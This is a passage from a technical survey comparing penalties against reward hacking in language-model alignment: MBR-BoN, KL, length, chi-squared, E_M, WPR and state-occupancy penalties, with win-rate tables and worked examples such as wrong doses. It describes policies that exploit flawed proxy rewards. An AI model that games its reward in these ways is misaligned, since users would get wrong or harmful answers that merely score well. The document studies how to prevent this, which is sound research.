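Ichihara and colleagues tested the method again with Mistral, the same datasets and the same gold reward, but reported win rates instead of average scores. A method wins when Eurus scores its output above the one from plain best-of-N, and a tie counts as half a win. "Central" selection uses the MBR value alone, and "Wasserstein" is MBR-BoN. The KL method adds β · log π₀(y|x) to the reward.

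| Dataset and proxy | Proxy–gold correlation | Random | Central | Wasserstein | Length only | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm, OASST | 0.39 | 20.5 | 36.0 | 50.6 | 52.0 | 47.7 |
| AlpacaFarm, SHP-Large | 0.29 | 30.3 | 42.8 | 50.2 | 50.3 | 26.4 |
| AlpacaFarm, SHP-XL | 0.35 | 29.4 | 40.8 | 49.0 | 50.2 | 26.2 |
| Harmlessness, OASST | 0.37 | 26.7 | 40.8 | 52.1 | 52.2 | 48.2 |
| Harmlessness, SHP-Large | 0.09 | 52.7 | 57.4 | 62.2 | 54.8 | 46.9 |
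| Harmlessness, SHP-XL | 0.14 | 46.3 | 50.7 | 57.1 | 54.2 | 40.4 |
| Helpfulness, OASST | 0.39 | 23.6 | 41.4 | 52.5 | 52.7 | 44.9 |
| Helpfulness, SHP-Large | 0.38 | 23.7 | 39.2 | 52.4 | 49.9 | 19.9 |
| Helpfulness, SHP-XL | 0.50 | 15.1 | 33.2 | 50.1 | 50.8 | 13.9 |

Most of the Wasserstein gains are small. With two other proxies, PairRM and RM-Mistral-7B, the win rates were between 49.9 and 50.7 on all three datasets. If there were no ties, chance could move a win rate on 805 prompts by about 3.5 points in either direction (at 95% confidence). Only 2 of the 15 Wasserstein results differ from 50 by more than that.

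Win rates can understate the effect of a penalty, because two methods tie whenever they select the same output. If the penalty changed the selection on a tenth of the prompts and won 60% of those comparisons, the overall win rate would be only 51%. A penalty may also prevent a few very bad outputs while making many others slightly worse. That would raise the average score but not the win rate, and it could explain why the two papers give such different impressions of the same method.

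The highest win rate, 62.2%, came with SHP-Large, an almost useless proxy whose correlation with the gold reward was only 0.09 on the harmlessness prompts. Even a random output beat the best-of-N output 52.7% of the time, so anything that reduced this proxy's influence was likely to help. The proxy was still of some use, since combining it with the MBR value did better than central selection alone (57.4%). But a developer who finds that random selection beats best-of-N should replace the reward model before adjusting β.

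Random selection follows the reference policy exactly, but it still did worse than central selection for all 15 combinations of dataset and proxy. Part of the MBR term's benefit therefore comes from central answers tending to be better, as measured by Eurus, and not from staying close to the reference policy's overall behaviour.

Results for the stochastic Wasserstein method, which has the theoretical guarantee, support this reading. As β grows, the method approaches random selection instead of central selection, and its win rates were only 49.5% to 51.2%.

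### Why the KL results look so bad

The KL method lost to plain best-of-N in nearly every setting, but the tuning procedure exaggerates its weakness. At β = 0 it is identical to best-of-N, so its win rate would be exactly 50%. The smallest β that Ichihara and colleagues tried was 0.0001, and tuning selected it every time, which suggests that even this value was too large.

The penalty is large because it adds up over every word. In the example about Broadway actors, its standard deviation across the 128 responses was 1,039. Even at β = 0.0001, the penalty shifts the totals by about 0.1, enough to change the selection if the rewards are close. A finer search would probably have brought the win rates close to 50%, in line with the marginal improvement Jinnai and colleagues found.

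The correlation between an output's length and its probability under the reference policy was between −0.85 and −0.92, so a KL penalty on single outputs is largely a penalty on length, even with a better β.

### A penalty based only on length

Ichihara and colleagues also tried a much simpler method, which selects the output with the highest value of

R(x, y) − β / |y|

where |y| is the number of tokens. This isn't a proximity term. It uses neither the other samples nor the reference policy's probabilities, and its derivation rewards distance from a distribution that favours short texts. With β = 20, the value selected for OASST on all three datasets, the penalty is 1 for a 20-token answer, 0.2 for a 100-token answer and 0.1 for a 200-token answer. It therefore mostly discourages very short answers.

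The length penalty did about as well as the Wasserstein penalty. It had the higher win rate in nine of the 15 combinations, the Wasserstein penalty had the higher win rate in five, and the two tied in one. Excluding the two harmlessness results where the proxy was nearly useless, the average win rate was 50.8% for length and 50.6% for Wasserstein.

This is probably because the gold reward tends to be higher for longer answers. Across all candidates on AlpacaFarm, the correlation between length and the Eurus score was just 0.11. Among the five candidates with the highest OASST reward, it was 0.27, so choosing a longer answer from the top few tended to raise the gold reward. With SHP-Large as the proxy, the same correlation was −0.04, and the length penalty gained almost nothing. It is unknown whether people would also prefer the longer answers.

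For most of these settings, then, there is no evidence that comparing meanings helps. The best evidence that it does comes from the harmlessness prompts with SHP-Large, where the Wasserstein penalty beat the length penalty by more than seven points. Something about the central answers other than their length mattered there, which could have been their meaning, a shared topic or a stock phrase, since the embedding responds to all three.

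### The missing comparison

Neither paper tests different kinds of metric as the regularizer. Jinnai and colleagues used cosine similarity between sentence embeddings in every selection experiment and tested COMET only for its correlation with distance. Ichihara and colleagues used the same embedding model. No published study appears to compare surface-overlap, embedding and learned metrics as the proximity term on the same pool of outputs.

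The closest study is *Better Instruction-Following Through Minimum Bayes Risk* (2024), which compares metrics for choosing the candidate most similar to the other samples. This is equivalent to giving the proximity term a very large weight β. Using an LLM judge to compare each candidate with the other samples beat surface-overlap and embedding metrics on two instruction-following benchmarks, AlpacaEval and MT-Bench. It also beat best-of-N with an LLM judge that scored each candidate on its own. But both benchmarks use language models as graders, which may favour outputs that another language model selected, and higher quality doesn't show that the selection preserved the reference policy's behaviour.

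Two other comparisons come from tasks that only resemble proximity regularization. In *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (2026), a model reads an answer and guesses the instruction behind it, and the reward is the similarity between the guess and the real instruction. Of the similarity functions tested, a simple word-level F1 worked best, ahead of BERTScore, sentence embeddings and language models. One explanation given is that "New York City" and "Los Angeles" have similar embeddings but are different answers.

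*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) trains a model with DPO to reconstruct a text from another model's internal representation of it. Choosing the training pairs by BERTScore slightly reduced how much of the gist and detail survived. Choosing them with an LLM judge of gist or detail improved both, even though BERTScore fell. The evaluation also scored gist and detail, which probably favoured selection by the judge.

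BERTScore did poorly in both studies. Word overlap did better than language models at matching instructions but worse than an LLM judge in central selection. The difference may come from text length, because one changed word makes up much more of a short instruction than of a long answer. A developer therefore can't rely on either ranking for a different task.

### How to run the comparison

The missing experiment would be fairly simple, because one pool of outputs can serve for every metric:

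1. Choose prompts for which particular behaviours matter, such as questions about doses, requests that the reference policy refuses and instructions with a required format.
2. Draw 128 outputs per prompt and score them once with a proxy reward that has known flaws.
3. Compute MBR values with chrF, sentence-embedding cosine, BERTScore, COMET or BLEURT, and an entailment model.
4. For each metric, set β so that selection gives up the same amount of proxy reward compared with plain best-of-N.
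5. Count the changes in behaviour among the selected outputs.

Without the fourth step, a metric could look safer just because its scores vary more, which makes its penalty stronger. Repeating the comparison at several levels of sacrificed reward would show whether the ranking of the metrics depends on how strong the penalty is.

Raters should count harmful changes, such as wrong numbers and names, reversed instructions, missing warnings, refusals that became compliance, switches of language and changes in tone. The rates of these changes in random samples and plain best-of-N would serve as baselines. Raters should also record how often a penalty rejected an answer they considered better, because a metric that blocks every change would otherwise look ideal.

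Two controls would help isolate the effect of meaning. The first is the length penalty. The second shuffles the MBR values among candidates of similar length, which preserves any relation between the values and length but removes their relation to content. If selection works equally well with the shuffled values, the metric's sensitivity to meaning contributes nothing.

The number of prompts needed depends on how rare the failures are. To distinguish a 4% rate of wrong numbers from a 2% rate with the usual 80% power, a developer would need about 1,140 prompts if the two sets of outputs were independent. Fewer may be enough because the outputs selected with each metric come from the same pool. Raters also have to check an output only once if it is selected with several metrics.

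The results would also show whether a penalty ratio measured on edited outputs predicts failures in real selection. If it does, developers could skip the full experiment and choose a metric from edit tests alone.

If every existing metric failed, training a new one might be hard. Eikema and colleagues tried to fine-tune BERTScore and BLEURT to give low similarity to responses of different types, such as a list and a paragraph, but the resulting metrics performed poorly with every training setting they tried.

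### Regularization without comparing texts

Several recent methods reduce reward hacking in best-of-N without a similarity metric. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, replace the KL divergence with the χ² divergence:

D(π, π₀) = ½ · Σ π₀(y|x) · ( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) − 1 )²,  summed over all outputs y

The best policy under this penalty multiplies each output's original probability by a weight:

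w(y) = max( 0, (R(x, y) − λ) / β )

The method draws N outputs and uses them to find the λ that makes the average weight equal to 1. It then goes through a second set of outputs, accepting each with a probability proportional to its weight, and returns the first one accepted.

Suppose four equally likely outputs have rewards of 1.0, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1. Under the χ² penalty with β = 0.5, λ is 0.1 and the outputs are selected with probabilities of 45%, 35%, 20% and 0%. With β = 0.1, λ is 0.7 and only the first two can be selected, with probabilities of 75% and 25%. A KL penalty with β = 0.1 would give the first output 88%, because its weights grow exponentially with the reward. The χ² penalty therefore gives less of an advantage to an output whose reward is overestimated.

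In plain best-of-N, N must be large enough to find good outputs but small enough to limit reward hacking. The χ² method separates these two purposes, so its guarantee doesn't get worse as N grows. Huang and colleagues also prove that the method makes better use of an accurate reward model. If the reward model's error falls to an eighth, the method's guaranteed limit on lost quality does too, while the limit for plain best-of-N, even with the best N, may fall only to a quarter. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, best-of-N's accuracy rose and then fell as N increased, while the χ² method's accuracy hardly fell.

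Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, qualify this conclusion. They note that well-tuned best-of-N mostly did better than the χ² method in the earlier experiments. They also prove that if the goal is a high win rate rather than a high average reward, best-of-N with the right N is about as good as any method can be, while the χ² method can be much worse than their alternative. Block co-wrote both papers.

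An alternative uses the E_M divergence, which penalizes an output only if its probability rises to more than M times its original value. The resulting method keeps the top 1/M of the samples by reward and returns one of them at random. With N = 128 and M = 16, it chooses among the eight highest-scoring outputs.

No output can then become more than M times as likely as it was under the reference policy, however many samples the developer draws. If the reference policy produces a bad answer once in a million samples, the method with M = 16 returns it at most once in 62,500 attempts. This limit gives much less protection against common mistakes. If one sample in fifty contains a wrong dose and the proxy reward scores those samples above all others, the method returns a wrong dose about 32% of the time, compared with 92% for plain best-of-N with 128 samples.

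Both methods ignore the content of the outputs. If a harmless paraphrase and a tenfold dose have the same reward, they have the same chance of selection, so no setting blocks one and allows the other. Ignoring content also means that neither method has a metric with blind spots to exploit. They suit a developer who wants to limit how much more frequent any mistake can become but has no reliable metric for the mistakes that matter.

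### Penalizing what the reward model finds unfamiliar

Yu and colleagues instead penalize outputs that look unusual to the reward model. They take the internal features that the reward model computes for a text and train a small second network to predict them, using typical outputs of the reference policy. The prediction tends to be accurate for familiar outputs and poor for unusual ones, so the squared prediction error can serve as a penalty:

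R(x, y) − λ · ‖ predicted features − actual features ‖²

This λ sets the strength of the penalty, as β does elsewhere. The method doesn't compare outputs with each other, so the computation grows only in proportion to N.

They tested it with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and the OASST reward on GSM8K, harder maths problems (MATH-500) and a varied set of reasoning tasks (BIG-Bench Hard). They trained the second network only on GSM8K. The table shows the percentage of correct answers at the best N and, after the slash, at N = 512.

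| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only | 79.3 / 71.5 | 11.5 / 8.5 | 17.3 / 1.7 |
| Reward and penalty | 82.6 / 81.1 | 12.3 / 10.1 | 18.5 / 11.0 |
| Penalty only | 81.3 / 80.3 | 13.6 / 11.9 | 22.9 / 22.1 |

These gains are larger and clearer than those of MBR-BoN, and they were measured by counting correct answers rather than by using another reward model. However, the two methods were tested on different tasks, so the figures don't show which is better. On the two harder sets, the penalty did best without any reward. Similarly, central selection beat best-of-N on the harmlessness prompts with SHP-Large.

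Some of the improvement may come from penalizing unfamiliar formatting. In one example, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer near the top, and the penalty moved it close to the bottom. Yu and colleagues attribute the drop partly to the answer not following the required format. Penalizing unfamiliar formatting helps when correct answers usually follow the instructions, but it wouldn't detect a wrong number in a correctly formatted answer.

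The choice of features matters, as the choice of metric does for MBR-BoN. At the same penalty strength, accuracy on GSM8K at N = 512 was 81.0% when the second network learned to predict the reward model's features and 74.9% when it learned to predict those of a randomly initialized network. But a penalty based on the reward model's own features may miss the same errors that the reward model misses. If the reward model represents 50 mg and 500 mg almost identically, it may give both answers the same score, and their prediction errors will probably be about the same too.

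## Semantic distance and KL divergence in training

Reinforcement learning applies the proximity penalty throughout training. The MBR objective would be expensive to use there, because every prompt would need a pool of samples from the reference policy in addition to the outputs being trained on. KL divergence needs no such pool. A language model writes one token at a time, so the KL penalty on an output is a sum over its tokens:

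β · Σ log[ π(yₙ) / π₀(yₙ) ],  summed over the tokens yₙ of the output

Each probability depends on the prompt and the preceding tokens. The reference policy can compute all of its probabilities in one pass over the finished output, so the penalty adds very little computation.

*Semantic-Aware Wasserstein Policy Regularization for Large Language Model Alignment* (Na, Na et al., 2026) keeps this token-by-token structure but makes the penalty depend on what the tokens mean. Its method, Wasserstein Policy Regularization (WPR), compares the two policies' next-token probabilities and penalizes moving probability to a related token less than to an unrelated one.

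### Cat, kitten and table

Na and colleagues illustrate the idea with a picture of a small cat and the question "What is in this image?" The vocabulary has four words: cat, kitten, dog and table. The reference policy usually answers "cat", one optimized policy usually answers "kitten", and another usually answers "table".

If each policy gives its most likely word a probability of 85% and the other three words 5% each, the KL divergence from the reference policy is 2.27 for both optimized policies. For the Wasserstein distance, suppose the vectors for "cat" and "kitten" are 0.3 apart and those for "cat" and "table" are 1.2 apart. In both cases 80% of the probability has to move, so the distance is 0.8 · 0.3 = 0.24 for the kitten policy and 0.8 · 1.2 = 0.96 for the table policy.

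### How WPR computes the penalty

For each position in an output, WPR takes five steps:

1. Compute both policies' probabilities for the next token.
2. Look up the cost C of moving probability between each pair of tokens. This is the Euclidean distance between their vectors in the reference policy's embedding table, which holds one fixed vector per token, whatever the context.
3. Set up a transport problem with some smoothing. The best plan P minimizes Σ P·C − H(P)/λ, where the entropy H(P) is higher when the plan spreads probability over many routes. As λ grows, the solution approaches the ordinary Wasserstein distance. Na and colleagues use λ = 100.
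4. Solve the problem with Sinkhorn iterations. With K = exp(−λC), the algorithm alternates between u = π / (Kv) and v = π₀ / (Kᵀu). The first update makes the plan match the optimized policy's probabilities, and the second makes it match the reference policy's.
5. Compute φ = (1/λ) · log u for the token that the model actually wrote, and use β · φ in place of the KL penalty on that token.

The dual variable φ of the transport problem measures how quickly the distance grows as the policy gives a token more probability, up to a constant shared by all tokens. In the example, without smoothing, φ is 0.3 higher for "kitten" than for "cat" under the first optimized policy, and 1.2 higher for "table" than for "cat" under the second. The corresponding gap in the KL penalty is 5.67 in both cases.

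The sign of φ is worth checking when reimplementing the method. The paper prints the formula with a minus sign, which contradicts its definition of u as exp(λφ) and would turn the penalty into a bonus for departing from the reference policy.

The full problem is too large to solve at every token. Gemma, the model family in the main experiments, has a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens, so the cost matrix would have about 65 billion entries. WPR therefore keeps only the distances from each token to its 512 nearest neighbours and treats every other token as infinitely far away. It also keeps only the 128 most probable tokens from each policy, plus the token that was generated, and assigns the remaining probability to a single dummy token. With these truncations, training takes 2.5% longer than with KL. Peak memory rises from 64 to 79 GB, mainly because of the cost matrix.

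### Results against KL

Na and colleagues trained Gemma-2B with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, on two tasks, summarizing Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset and continuing dialogues from hh-rlhf. They tuned β separately for each penalty. GPT-4o then compared pairs of outputs, and the table shows how often it preferred the model trained with each penalty.

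| Penalty | TL;DR, against reference policy | TL;DR, against KL | hh-rlhf, against reference policy | hh-rlhf, against KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL | 0.848 | – | 0.828 | – |
| Forward KL | 0.316 | 0.040 | 0.808 | 0.564 |
| Total variation | 0.364 | 0.052 | 0.748 | 0.376 |
| χ² | 0.904 | 0.540 | 0.796 | 0.344 |
| Wasserstein | 0.924 | 0.608 | 0.852 | 0.616 |

Forward KL swaps the two policies in the formula, and total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability.

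WPR's advantage was smaller with other models. Its win rate against KL was 0.532 with Gemma-7B on TL;DR and 0.560 with a 1.8-billion-parameter Qwen model on hh-rlhf. On MT-Bench, WPR scored 4.27 and KL scored 4.00. But forward KL, which has no semantic component, scored 4.25, so most of that gain doesn't require a semantic distance.

The code results come from running the programs, so they don't depend on a language model's judgment. On 5,000 problems from the APPS dataset, CodeGemma-7B solved 8.79% after training with WPR and 8.32% after training with KL, compared with 7.84% before reinforcement learning. WPR was ahead at all three levels of difficulty, but its overall lead was only about 24 problems. If the two models' results were independent, chance would often produce a gap of that size.

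### How strong the evidence is

Each win rate comes from 50 randomly chosen prompts, with the procedure repeated five times. With 250 comparisons, chance can move a win rate by about six points in either direction (at 95% confidence). The two main results, 0.608 and 0.616, are clearly above 0.5, but the Gemma-7B result is not. The repetitions used the same trained models, so they don't measure how much the results vary between training runs.

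On hh-rlhf, the judge compared responses only by helpfulness, so a model that had stopped refusing dangerous requests could have won.

It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from the semantic distances. Switching from Euclidean to cosine distance raised the TL;DR win rate from 0.608 to 0.644, a difference within the margin of error. Using embeddings from the larger Gemma-7B to train Gemma-2B lowered the win rate to 0.556. Increasing the Sinkhorn iterations from 10 to 30, which should make the distance more accurate, lowered it to 0.536, and reducing them to 5 lowered it to 0.328.

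Total variation is a rough control for the effect of semantic distance. It equals the unsmoothed Wasserstein distance when every pair of different tokens is exactly 1 apart, so it ignores meaning, and it did much worse than WPR. However, it also lacks WPR's smoothing, and Na and colleagues attribute its poor TL;DR result to unstable training. A better control would shuffle the token vectors so that the distances no longer reflect meaning, and leave the rest of WPR unchanged. Na and colleagues have released their code, so another team could run this test.

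### What the WPR penalty protects

During training on TL;DR, the WPR penalty had a correlation of 0.917 with the KL penalty, so the two share about 84% of their variation. The algebra helps to explain this. Since u equals π / (Kv), the penalty on a token y is

φ(y) = (1/λ) · log[ π(y) / Σ K(y, j) · v(j) ],  summed over all tokens j

The WPR penalty is a log ratio like KL's, except that the sum in its denominator also gives the token credit for its neighbours. Na and colleagues scaled each penalty by its own β and found that WPR's rose about 0.58 times as fast as KL's, so it was generally more lenient.

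To test whether the penalty reflects meaning, they used BERTScore to measure the similarity between responses from the optimized and reference policies, then correlated it with the negative of each penalty. On TL;DR, the correlation was 0.216 for WPR and 0.173 for KL. On hh-rlhf, it was 0.175 for WPR and 0.017 for KL. WPR has the higher correlation on both datasets, but it explains less than 5% of the variation in BERTScore, and BERTScore changes little when a response contains wrong numbers.

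WPR can miss a change in meaning when the tokens exchanged have nearby embeddings. Without smoothing and truncation, the penalties on two tokens can differ by at most β times the distance between their vectors, which is the pair bound from best-of-N applied to tokens. Embedding tables tend to place tokens close together when they appear in similar contexts, as different digits or opposites such as "increase" and "decrease" could. If "5" and "6" are close, changing a dose from 50 mg to 60 mg adds very little to the penalty.

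Na and colleagues don't report which tokens are close to digits, negations or opposites. They also didn't count wrong numbers, reversed meanings or lost refusals in the outputs, so the study has no direct evidence of how well WPR prevents harmful changes.

One of their sample summaries reverses a detail of the original post. In the post, a driver gets through the gate of an apartment complex, and the gate then lowers and blocks an aggressive driver behind. The WPR model's summary says, "Gate raised up blocking him out". Despite the reversal, GPT-4o preferred this summary to the KL model's, which invented a minor collision and gave the driver an age. A single example doesn't show how often this happens or whether the penalty contributed to it.

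WPR may handle a dropped negation better than sentence embeddings. If the reference policy writes "Do not take more than 50 mg" and the optimized policy leaves out "not", the penalty depends on the distance between "not" and "take", which are not obviously close. The surrounding text can't dilute the penalty, because WPR adds up penalties over tokens instead of averaging their vectors. But for the same reason, WPR does little to reduce the penalty for a paraphrase with a different structure. "Keep the daily dose at or below 50 mg" starts with a word unrelated to "Do", so WPR penalizes the change at the first token. WPR mainly reduces the penalty when a similar word replaces the original, which is also what happens when a number changes.

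A developer can check for this problem before training by listing the nearest neighbours of each digit and of words such as "not", "never" and "must". If a neighbour would be a dangerous substitute, the developer can edit the cost matrix to increase its distance from the original word or digit. This takes almost no effort, but it cannot correct errors that depend on context, such as naming the wrong one of two people.

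### Other semantic methods

Outside language models, researchers have also penalized policies based on the similarity of their actions. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Wasserstein Regularization via Optimal Transport Maps*, Omura, Mukuta and colleagues used a Wasserstein penalty in reinforcement learning from a fixed dataset and reported results comparable or superior to those of widely used methods.

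Two other methods from 2026 account for the meaning of answers in preference training. *S-SPPO*, presented at the ICML conference, addresses a fault in self-play training, where a model generates several answers and an automatic judge scores them. The judge can confidently prefer one of two answers that mean the same thing, so the method counts such pairs as ties. If the similarity measure wrongly treated 50 mg and 500 mg as equivalent, the method would record a tie and discard the judge's preference for the correct dose.

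*Latent Adversarial Regularization For Offline Preference Optimization* penalizes differences between the internal representations of the optimized model and the reference policy, on the grounds that similar tokens don't guarantee similar behaviour. Comparing representations may also miss some differences in behaviour.

### The case for KL divergence

KL divergence doesn't need a similarity metric, so there is no metric to choose, test or exploit. It penalizes every output that is unlikely under the reference policy, including kinds of error that nobody thought to test for.

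KL divergence can even have a good penalty ratio, penalizing harmful changes more than harmless ones. Suppose the reference policy varies its wording but rarely gets a number wrong. It gives an unusual but harmless synonym a probability of 10% at one point in an answer, and a wrong digit a probability of 0.1% at another. If the optimized policy raises each probability to 1, the KL penalties are log 10 = 2.3 for the synonym and log 1,000 = 6.9 for the digit, a ratio of 3. This ratio depends on the reference policy's probabilities, so it falls to 1 when the reference policy gives the harmful and harmless changes the same probability.

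Experiments also suggest that KL divergence tracks something developers want to preserve. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) studied forgetting, in which training on a new task damages abilities the model already had. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on maths, science questions and tool use, and measured forgetting with six unrelated benchmarks. Reinforcement learning caused much less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers) when both performed equally well on the new task, even though the reward contained no KL penalty.

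The best predictor of forgetting was the forward KL divergence between the original and trained models on prompts from the new task. A curve based on this divergence explained 71% of the variation in forgetting among the language models.

To compare many predictors of forgetting, Shenfeld and colleagues used a small network that classified handwritten digits as odd or even. Any even digit counted as correct for an even image, so many policies could solve the task perfectly. They measured forgetting on pictures of clothing, which the network had learned to classify earlier.

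| Measure of change | Share of variation in forgetting explained |
|---|---|
| Forward KL | 96% |
| KL in the direction used as a penalty | 93% |
| Total variation | 80% |
| Euclidean (L2) distance between output probabilities | 56% |
| Internal activations (two measures) | 52% and 55% |
| Weights (three measures) | 34% to 58% |

Shenfeld and colleagues also calculated which correct labels would keep the network closest to its original policy in KL divergence. Supervised training on these labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because the researchers controlled the divergence directly.

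The study included no distance based on meaning, so its results can't show whether KL would predict forgetting better than a Wasserstein distance. The low figures for internal activations are a reason for caution about penalties based on representations, but a learned penalty could behave differently from the simple distances in the table.

*Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a weaker relationship, with a correlation of only 0.52 between KL divergence and forgetting across several language models, training methods and datasets. Reinforcement learning still produced both less divergence and less forgetting. Forgetting is different from reward hacking, since a model can keep its old abilities and still learn to exploit the reward.

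### Rare outputs with extreme rewards

A low KL divergence doesn't rule out severe reward hacking. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved this in *Catastrophic Goodhart* for rewards with heavy-tailed errors. In a heavy-tailed distribution, the probability of exceeding a value falls more slowly than any exponential as the value grows, so extreme values are more common than in a normal distribution.

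Suppose the reference policy produces outputs with a proxy reward above t with probability 1/t². Outputs with a reward above 1,000 occur once in a million samples. If the optimized policy produces them 1% of the time and otherwise matches the reference policy, its average reward rises by at least about 10, with a KL divergence of 0.08. Outputs with a reward above 1,000,000 occur once in a trillion samples. If the optimized policy instead produces these once in 100,000 samples, its average reward also rises by at least about 10, but the KL divergence is only 0.00015.

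The optimized policy can therefore gain arbitrarily high proxy reward while the divergence approaches zero. Its true quality stays about the same, because nearly all of its outputs are unchanged. Kwa and colleagues also proved that if the error is light-tailed and independent of true quality, and true quality has no upper limit, reducing β raises the true quality of the best policy without limit.

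Kwa and colleagues then looked at two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, and found rewards that were mostly consistent with light tails. An automatic search for high-scoring token sequences also found no way to raise the average reward much at a small KL divergence. Using the best sequence in 1% of outputs would raise the average reward by about 0.02, with a KL divergence of 13. They warn that future rewards could have heavier tails, and that the assumption of independence probably fails in practice. A developer can remove the heavy-tail problem by capping the reward.

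A similarity-based penalty would not solve this problem. If the distance between two texts can't exceed 1, moving probability to any output adds at most β to the penalty per unit of probability moved, however rare that output is. An output whose reward advantage is greater than β is therefore worth producing every time. KL's penalty has no such upper bound, so when rewards are light-tailed, limiting the divergence also limits the average reward. This is an advantage of KL in training, where the model can learn to produce outputs that best-of-N would almost never draw.

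The KL penalty still has to be strong enough, and the weight of 0.01 in the MetricX-24 translation experiment was not.

### Training with χ² divergence

*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan et al., 2024) argues that KL divergence lets the policy move too far towards outputs on which the reward model has little data. The best policy under a KL penalty multiplies an output's probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. If rewards range from 0 to 1 and β is 0.1, this factor can reach roughly e¹⁰, or 22,000. Adding a χ² penalty limits the factor to roughly 1 + 1/β, or 11.

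χ² preference optimization (χPO) changes one line of DPO. DPO trains on log z, where z is the probability of a response under the optimized policy divided by its probability under the reference policy. χPO replaces log z with z + log z. When z is large, the added term grows much faster than the logarithm, which discourages big increases in probability.

In an example from the paper, the reference policy gives an acceptable answer 50% of the time, a useless one 49%, an excellent one 0.5% and a terrible one 0.5%. The true rewards are 0.5 for the acceptable answer, 1 for the excellent one and 0 for the other two. The training data happens to contain neither the excellent nor the terrible answer, so the reward model can't distinguish them and gives the terrible one a reward of 1. With β = 0.1, the KL-regularized policy gives the terrible answer about 60% of the time, while the policy with the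 added χ² penalty gives it about 3%.

Huang and colleagues prove a general version of this result. The guarantee for χPO depends on how well the training data covers the good policy the developer hopes to match. DPO can require data that covers every policy the training might reach, which is much harder to collect. χPO avoids this requirement because the χ² divergence limits how much a reward model's average error can grow when the policy changes.

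The experimental results are less clear. In a comparison by Na and colleagues, a χ² penalty on each token narrowly beat KL on summaries (0.540) but lost on dialogue (0.344). They used reinforcement learning instead of χPO, so the comparison doesn't directly test χPO.

### Small changes that add up over many actions

The penalties discussed so far measure how much a policy's choices differ from those of the reference policy. When a model takes a series of actions, small changes in its choices can lead to very different outcomes. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) demonstrates this with a simulator of patients with type 1 diabetes, in which a policy decides how much insulin to give. The proxy reward includes the cost of insulin, so the optimized policy gives slightly less than the reference policy. Each dose is close to normal, but the patient's glucose level eventually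 moves far outside the healthy range.

They therefore penalize the optimized policy for differing from the reference policy in how often it visits each combination of state and action. In practice, they train a second network to distinguish the two policies' states and actions, and use its output to estimate the divergence.

Their theory assumes that the proxy reward and the true reward have a correlation of r on the reference policy's behaviour. The true improvement is then at least

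(1/r) · [ proxy improvement − √( (1 − r²) · χ² ) ]

Both improvements are in standard deviations, and χ² is the divergence between the visited states and actions, without the factor of ½ that some definitions include. With r = 0.4, a proxy improvement of one standard deviation guarantees a true improvement only if χ² is below 1.19. An improvement of that size requires a χ² of at least 1, so with a proxy this poor, the guarantee holds only in the narrow range between 1 and 1.19. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on the same framework.

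In the diabetes simulator, the reference policy had a true reward of −72.6 (in thousands), and training without a penalty lowered it to −599. Training with a KL penalty on actions gave −73.4, no better than the reference policy. A χ² penalty on visited states and actions gave −47.6, close to the −43.4 from training on the true reward. Penalties on visited states or state–action pairs also gave the best results in simulations of traffic and a pandemic, and in a simple grid world.

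Laidlaw and colleagues point out that the distinction disappears for a chatbot that answers a single message, because the whole answer is one action and no others follow it. In that setting, policies trained with a χ² penalty had a median gold reward of 16.94 and those trained with a KL penalty had 16.81, compared with 16.37 for the reference policy and 9.16 for training without a penalty. The difference between χ² and KL is smaller than the variation between KL training runs.

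The difference between wording and effect also matters for similarity metrics when a model uses tools or holds a long conversation. Two commands that delete different folders may differ by one word, while two very different scripts may produce the same files. A metric that compares only the text of the commands could therefore penalize a harmless change more than a harmful one. A developer would do better to compare the resulting files, records or messages.
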